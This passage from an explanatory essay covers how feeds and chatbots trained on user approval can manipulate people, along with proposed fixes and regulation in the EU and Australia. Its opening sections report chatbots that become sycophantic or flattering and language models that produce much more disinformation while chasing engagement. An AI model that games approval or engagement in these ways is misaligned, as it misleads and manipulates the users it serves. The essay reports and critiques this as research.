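*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test at Meta, where a chatbot was trained partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on about one message in a thousand. The test compared three versions that differed only in how much weight the hearts had. In a live A/B test, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger one by 28%. The chatbot's tone became noticeably bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, the model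 began ending messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when saying goodbye.

Later evidence suggests that people often approve of replies that may not be good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In separate data from users who had submitted ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later expressed regret, in words like "it wasn't me", about sending messages that Claude had written for them.

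Such cases became more common in the ratings data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings changed. Sycophancy is widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that, on average, chatbots flattered users and tended to agree with them across 30 decision tasks.

There is also some evidence that flattering chatbots change people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases its conclusion on a comparison between an AI designed to affirm users' views and one designed to stay neutral. If talking to friends feels harder, a user may turn to the chatbot more often, and a system with a long horizon could learn to pursue this kind of delayed gain. However, the researchers instructed their AI to be affirming, so it had not learned to pursue that gain.

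Chatbots can also write for newsfeeds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. A ranker on its own can only choose among existing posts, but one combined with such a model could have new posts written to engage each reader.

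## What can designers and regulators change?

A feed's effect on its users depends on every part of the loop, so people have proposed changes to each part. As described earlier, a company can change the reward, for instance by counting survey answers as well as clicks, and it can explore to get better data. It can also change what the learner gets credit for, or leave some choices to users. Regulators can require companies to disclose what a system optimises, and can forbid some designs.

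### No credit for changing the user

In the example with dry and sensational news, the far-sighted feed pushes sensational news because it gets credit for the clicks that come from the user's new taste. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose withholding that credit. The designer first identifies the parts of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means to an end, which they call "delicate" state. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it is hard to write down a reward for having the right beliefs, and a system that deliberately tried to influence them could easily do harm.

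The system then scores each action as if the delicate state had developed without it:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U\left(a,\, Z_{\bar a}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $a$ is the action being considered, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the preferences the user would have had after some default action $\bar a$. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead uses $Z_a$, the preferences that $a$ produces. In terms of the earlier causal diagrams, a system that uses $Z_{\bar a}$ counts reward from the direct path between posts and clicks and ignores reward from the path through the user's opinions.

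Suppose the default leaves the user's tastes as they are today. Ten showings of sensational news would bring 6.5 clicks, but they score only $10 \times 0.3 = 3.0$. Dry news still scores 4.0, so the system shows that instead. The company loses 2.5 clicks per user, or 38% of what it could have had.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream. It earns 10 points by a short path and 1 point by a long one, because the ice cream melts on the way. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so, but an agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still blocking it. Pushing them therefore gains it nothing, and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

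A designer could get the same result by penalising the agent for pushing people into rivers. But nobody can list every change of taste or opinion that a feed should be penalised for, and this method doesn't need such a list.

The method removes the incentive to change users but does not prevent drift. If the ice-cream agent makes a random move 10% of the time, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then uses the short path. The news feed has the same weakness. After two random showings of sensational news, it would take the user's new taste as its starting point and drift as the myopic system did. Unlike a myopic system, though, the feed can still plan ahead in other ways, such as saving part of a series for tomorrow.

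The researchers tested it on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, where an outer loop repeatedly copies the most accurate click predictors. The predictors learned as usual, but the outer loop now scored them as if users' interests had stayed the same, or had developed in a way that didn't depend on the predictors' choices. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. (Context swapping also slowed the drift at first, but eventually increased it.)

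Because only the outer loop changed, the equivalent for a real company would be to change how it picks the winners of A/B tests. That selection process has the longest horizons, so adopting a path-specific ranker without changing the process would leave much of the problem in place.

Even completely random recommendations caused some drift on the simulated site, because its users become more interested in anything they see. Farquhar and colleagues' method is safe only for "stable" states, meaning those that side effects are unlikely to harm. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But the method would fail if the content that most interests someone also radicalises them, because the feed would then radicalise people without having any incentive to do so.

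Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. In the test, users' interests counted as delicate but their loyalty to the site did not, on the grounds that earning loyalty through good service is acceptable. In a real feed, loyalty can also mean compulsive checking, and a system allowed to plan ways to increase loyalty could learn to encourage such checking.

A more practical difficulty is that the score depends on how often a user would click tomorrow if they saw sensational news today but their tastes developed as if they had seen dry news. That combination never occurs, and no experiment can measure the resulting clicks more than one step ahead, so designers would have to simulate them with a model of how users change.

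### Rehearsing a feed before release

Carroll and colleagues built such a model in their 2022 work on preference shifts. They want companies to estimate how a new policy would change its users before any user sees it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect logs of what earlier feeds showed and what each user chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences at each moment. The logs don't contain preferences, so the network converts its estimates into predicted choices and learns from the choices that users actually made.
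3. Give the network a real user's history and let the new policy pick the next items. The network predicts what the user would choose, adds that to the history, and the policy picks again.
4. Repeat this for many users, and compare where their preferences end up with where they might have gone otherwise.

For the comparison, Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and treat a large departure from these as a reason to investigate. They do this instead of trying to define good and bad changes. One safe shift is no change at all, and the other, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would follow from random recommendations.

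A company can also build the comparison into training. The penalised system maximises the sum of three values for each item a user chooses:

$$r(u_t) + r(u_0) + r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

The first term is the item's value under the user's current tastes, which is ordinary engagement. The second uses the tastes the user started with, and the third uses the tastes they would have developed under a random feed. A policy that gains engagement only by changing users' tastes scores poorly on the other two terms.

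The table gives the results in the simulated world described earlier, where some tastes make users easier to satisfy.

| Value of the recommendations | RL | Penalised RL | Myopic | Penalised myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 6.20 |
| By original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.99 | 3.61 |
| By tastes under a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.01 | 3.10 |
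| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 | 9.69 | 12.90 |

The combined score rises from 6.33 to 16.05, but this mainly shows that the training worked, since the researchers trained the penalised system to increase that sum. The separate rows are more informative because they show that the system's recommendations had substantial value by all three sets of tastes, not just the current ones.

Engagement fell by 30% as a result. Few companies would accept that voluntarily, though Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight. YouTube's engineers thought a gain of just 0.85% in watch time was worth reporting. The drop on a real platform could be much smaller, because the researchers designed this simulation so that changing users would increase engagement.

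These figures also assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used their learned model of those changes for both training and scoring, the penalised system still ranked first, but the estimates for the system without a penalty were much less accurate. The model estimated that system's combined score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. It estimated the system's value by the tastes of people under a random feed at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. A company relying on such a model would have picked the right system but underestimated how badly the other one treated people.

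Real users would be harder to model. The simulated users' tastes had a single dimension, and the network trained on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Carroll and colleagues also had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. In the simulation, a worse rule led to worse predictions of those choices. A company can check such predictions against what users actually choose, but it can't check the preferences themselves because nobody observes them.

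### Why a random feed is a doubtful baseline

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a feed's users with people who knew about everything available, could take it all in, and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such people exist, so they use random recommendations as a substitute, since these at least don't pursue any goal.

A random feed still influences people, though. It did so on Farquhar and colleagues' simulated site, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation it moved users towards different tastes from those the RL system favoured. In the example with dry and sensational news, if a random feed showed each kind half the time, users would also learn to like sensational news, and by the tenth visit they would click on it 71% of the time.

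| Tastes used to judge ten visits | All dry news | All sensational news |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| The user's after a random feed | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| The user's after the feed in question | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Combined score | 12.0 | 14.7 |

Dry news scores higher by the user's original tastes, but sensational news scores higher by the tastes that a random feed would produce and has the higher combined score. A system trained with this penalty would therefore choose an entirely sensational feed over an entirely dry one, which is the outcome the penalty was supposed to prevent.

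A random feed draws on whatever people have posted. If creators have spent years writing angry posts because the old ranker rewarded such posts, a random feed will be angry too. A chronological feed would have the same problem, and would add the influence of the accounts that the old ranker led people to follow.

Using only the user's original tastes avoids these problems but treats every change as suspect. If someone discovered classical music through a feed, that change in taste would count against the feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless policies. They also say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep people the same.

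### Letting users choose

Another approach is to ask users. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people the topics they seem to like, based on their activity in the app, and lets them edit the list. Instagram began testing the feature on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

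Instagram's editable topic list lets users tell the recommender that they don't want a topic, even if they keep clicking on it. But topics describe people's preferences crudely. Someone who likes politics but hates the shouting can't easily express that by adding or removing "politics". The tool also takes some effort to use, and its starting list comes from behaviour that the feed has already influenced. Instagram still decides how much weight to give a user's edits relative to their clicks.

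A chronological feed goes further by removing the ranking. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued against this at a press briefing in September 2026, while Australia was considering a law on the subject. He claimed that when people switch off the ranking, their engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026: *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

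These claims come from an executive whose company earns more when people use Instagram more, and "as much as" makes 50% an upper limit. The drop in engagement is still believable, since the comparisons at Twitter and Meta described earlier also found substantial falls. But Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, questions whether this is bad for anyone except the platforms. Constantin points out that Australian legislators saw time on the platform as part of the problem, so they wanted the result Mosseri was warning them about.

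The claim about satisfaction matters more because it concerns what users think of their feeds. The best independent evidence suggests a smaller difference, though it comes from another platform. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter users only slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets.

Mosseri's explanation is that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. Suppose someone follows 50 friends who each post once a week and 20 brands that each post three times a day. Friends then account for 50 of the 470 posts in the feed each week, or about 11%. Constantin replies that brands post so much because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it, and that they won't stop just because some users turn the ranking off.

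A platform could deal with this problem without going back to predicting engagement. If the feed showed at most one post per account per day, the brands' posts would fall to 140 a week and the friends' share would rise to 26%. The rule is simple enough for users to understand, and it doesn't learn from their reactions.

Turning off the ranking may also come too late for people who have used it for years. The experiment on X suggested that they still follow the accounts the ranking led them to. A control that lets people review those accounts might be more useful.

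### Why an audit goes out of date

Users can't see how their choices affect a ranker, and most will never investigate. Auditors can, but retraining can make their findings out of date. In the small feed with a click rate of $0.2 + 0.5t$, an auditor would record a rate of 30% at launch. After three rounds of retraining, the rate would be almost 39%, although nobody had changed the code or the objective.

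Real feeds also change because staff change them, as X did with its published weights and Meta did with its emergency measures in 2020.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that even repeated audits or up-to-date descriptions of the model wouldn't be enough. The usual documentation, a "model card", describes how a trained model performs and where it falls short, but not why the designers chose its learning method, what they expected it to do, or what evidence would prove them wrong. Without that information, an auditor can see that a feed has changed but can't tell whether it is still doing what its designers intended.

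In their 2022 whitepaper, Gilbert and colleagues propose an alternative called the Reward Report, a document that a company would keep updating for as long as the system runs. It records which kinds of feedback and which metrics to optimise the designers considered, and why they thought the states, actions and rewards they chose were appropriate. It also states in advance what would require them to revise it, such as new evidence about the system's performance, a change in the world around it, or an interaction between the two. The revisions don't follow a fixed schedule or depend on how often the model retrains.

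For example, a Reward Report on Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" might have contained these entries:

| Part of the report | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| What the system optimises | Points for interactions: 30 for a significant comment, 1 for a like |
| Why the designers chose this | Comments between friends suggest meaningful contact |
| Which feedback they considered | Users' reactions, but not changes in what parties and publishers post |
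| When they must revise the report | If misinformation is unusually common among reshared posts |

Facebook's own data scientists found that the last condition was true. With a Reward Report, their finding would have triggered a revision that outsiders could read. Gilbert and colleagues want trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations to use the reports, and third parties to be able to audit the reports and challenge them in court.

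But Facebook already knew about the problem, and a document doesn't force anyone to act. A company that writes its own conditions for revision can make them hard to meet. Publishing a feed's exact objective also helps people exploit it, although X's decision to publish its weights suggests that a large platform can tolerate this.

Researchers have made limited use of Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public collection with other contributors, and the 2023 version of their paper includes examples for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero, the film site MovieLens and a traffic-control project. These examples show that outsiders can fill in much of the form. None is a company's report on its own newsfeed, which would contain the information outsiders lack.

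### What the EU requires

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. They must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society, including to elections and fundamental rights, and pay for an independent audit every year.

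The largest platforms must repeat the risk assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The second requirement resembles the conditions in a Reward Report. It is less clear how it applies to a feed that changes through retraining, because new data can change the parameters without anyone launching a feature.

In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, began applying them to feed design. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, which keeps "rewarding" people with new videos and can put them in "autopilot mode". The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached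 its reported 2025 revenue goal of $186 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would fight them.

In July the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations as the features at issue.

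Removing autoplay or infinite scroll could help even if the ranker's objective stayed the same. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each item has some probability of hooking the user's impulsive self. If natural stopping points cut that probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the average session would fall from 14 items to 11, and its net value to the user would rise from 1 to 4. The user would lose only videos they hadn't really wanted. But the interruptions would annoy people who like continuous viewing, and a ranker with the same objective might learn to compensate with more compelling videos.

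The European Commission's latest case addresses the learning loop more directly. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the Commission objects that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. It is concerned that repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image could harm vulnerable adults and children. The preliminary finding covers both how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did to reduce it.

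This objection is too broad, because almost every personalised feed shows people more of what they interact with. Someone who watches cooking videos gets more cooking videos, and few people would want to ban that. The Commission will therefore need to say which subjects call for limits and how much repetition is too much. A platform could comply by capping the share of videos on those subjects in each session, but it would have to identify them reliably without hiding videos that help people who are struggling.

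The political-attitude experiments described earlier don't settle the matter, because they measured average effects on adults, while the Commission is worried about the mental health of a vulnerable minority.

All three cases are still at the preliminary stage, so the Commission has not yet established a breach in any of them. By the time it reaches a final decision on TikTok's feed, the company will probably have retrained the system many times. A ruling on the feed's design, or on a duty to keep measuring a particular harm, could therefore last longer than a ruling on a particular model, which would soon be out of date.

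### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia has gone further in giving users control. In September 2026 its government published a draft Digital Duty of Care Bill. In *My feed, My Way*, the Prime Minister announced that social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed included personalised recommendations.

Parliament passed the bill on 25 November, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), the government needed the Greens' support in the Senate, and the Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026) reports that the law also lets users sue platforms.

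Australia's feed rules are not yet in force. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) reports that the vote created a legal framework, which will be followed by a 12-month transition. Users could set their feed to open with posts from the accounts they follow every time they sign in, which would prevent a platform from honouring the choice once and then quietly returning to the ranked feed.

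The Bill's effect depends a lot on which feed people get if they ignore the notification. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred the unranked feed as the default. Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, reports that Communications Minister Anika Wells ruled this out, so the ranked feed would stay unless users chose otherwise. If only a tenth of users changed the setting, 90% would have the ranked feed under the government's approach, compared with 10% under the experts'. A pop-up that people have to answer would make the default less important, but its wording and the order of its buttons would matter more.

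The headline of Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) described the proposal as giving the algorithm "an off switch", but many people might prefer a third feed that is still personalised and optimises for something other than engagement. The draft law may allow this because it would let the minister decide which tools platforms must provide, though that would also give one politician a lot of power.

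Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. The censorship objection is serious against the broader duty to prevent harm, because a company facing a fine of 5% of its revenue has good reason to remove anything doubtful. It is much weaker against the feed rules, which let users decide how to order posts and don't require anyone to delete them.

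Other critics think the law is too narrow. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted that the draft defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct, so it probably wouldn't cover risks to democracy, media freedom or fundamental rights. The DSA covers all of these.

The choice of feed could matter most for new users, who haven't yet followed any accounts because an algorithm recommended them.

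If many Australians choose the unranked feed, the law could also help researchers study how creators adapt, which experiments on a few thousand people can't show. A large national shift would change what Australian publishers and politicians gain by posting outrage. Researchers could then compare Australian posts with those from a similar country, such as New Zealand, before and after the rules take effect. The comparison would be rough, because the two countries differ in other ways and many creators write for a worldwide audience. Researchers would need to start collecting posts before the transition ends to make this comparison.
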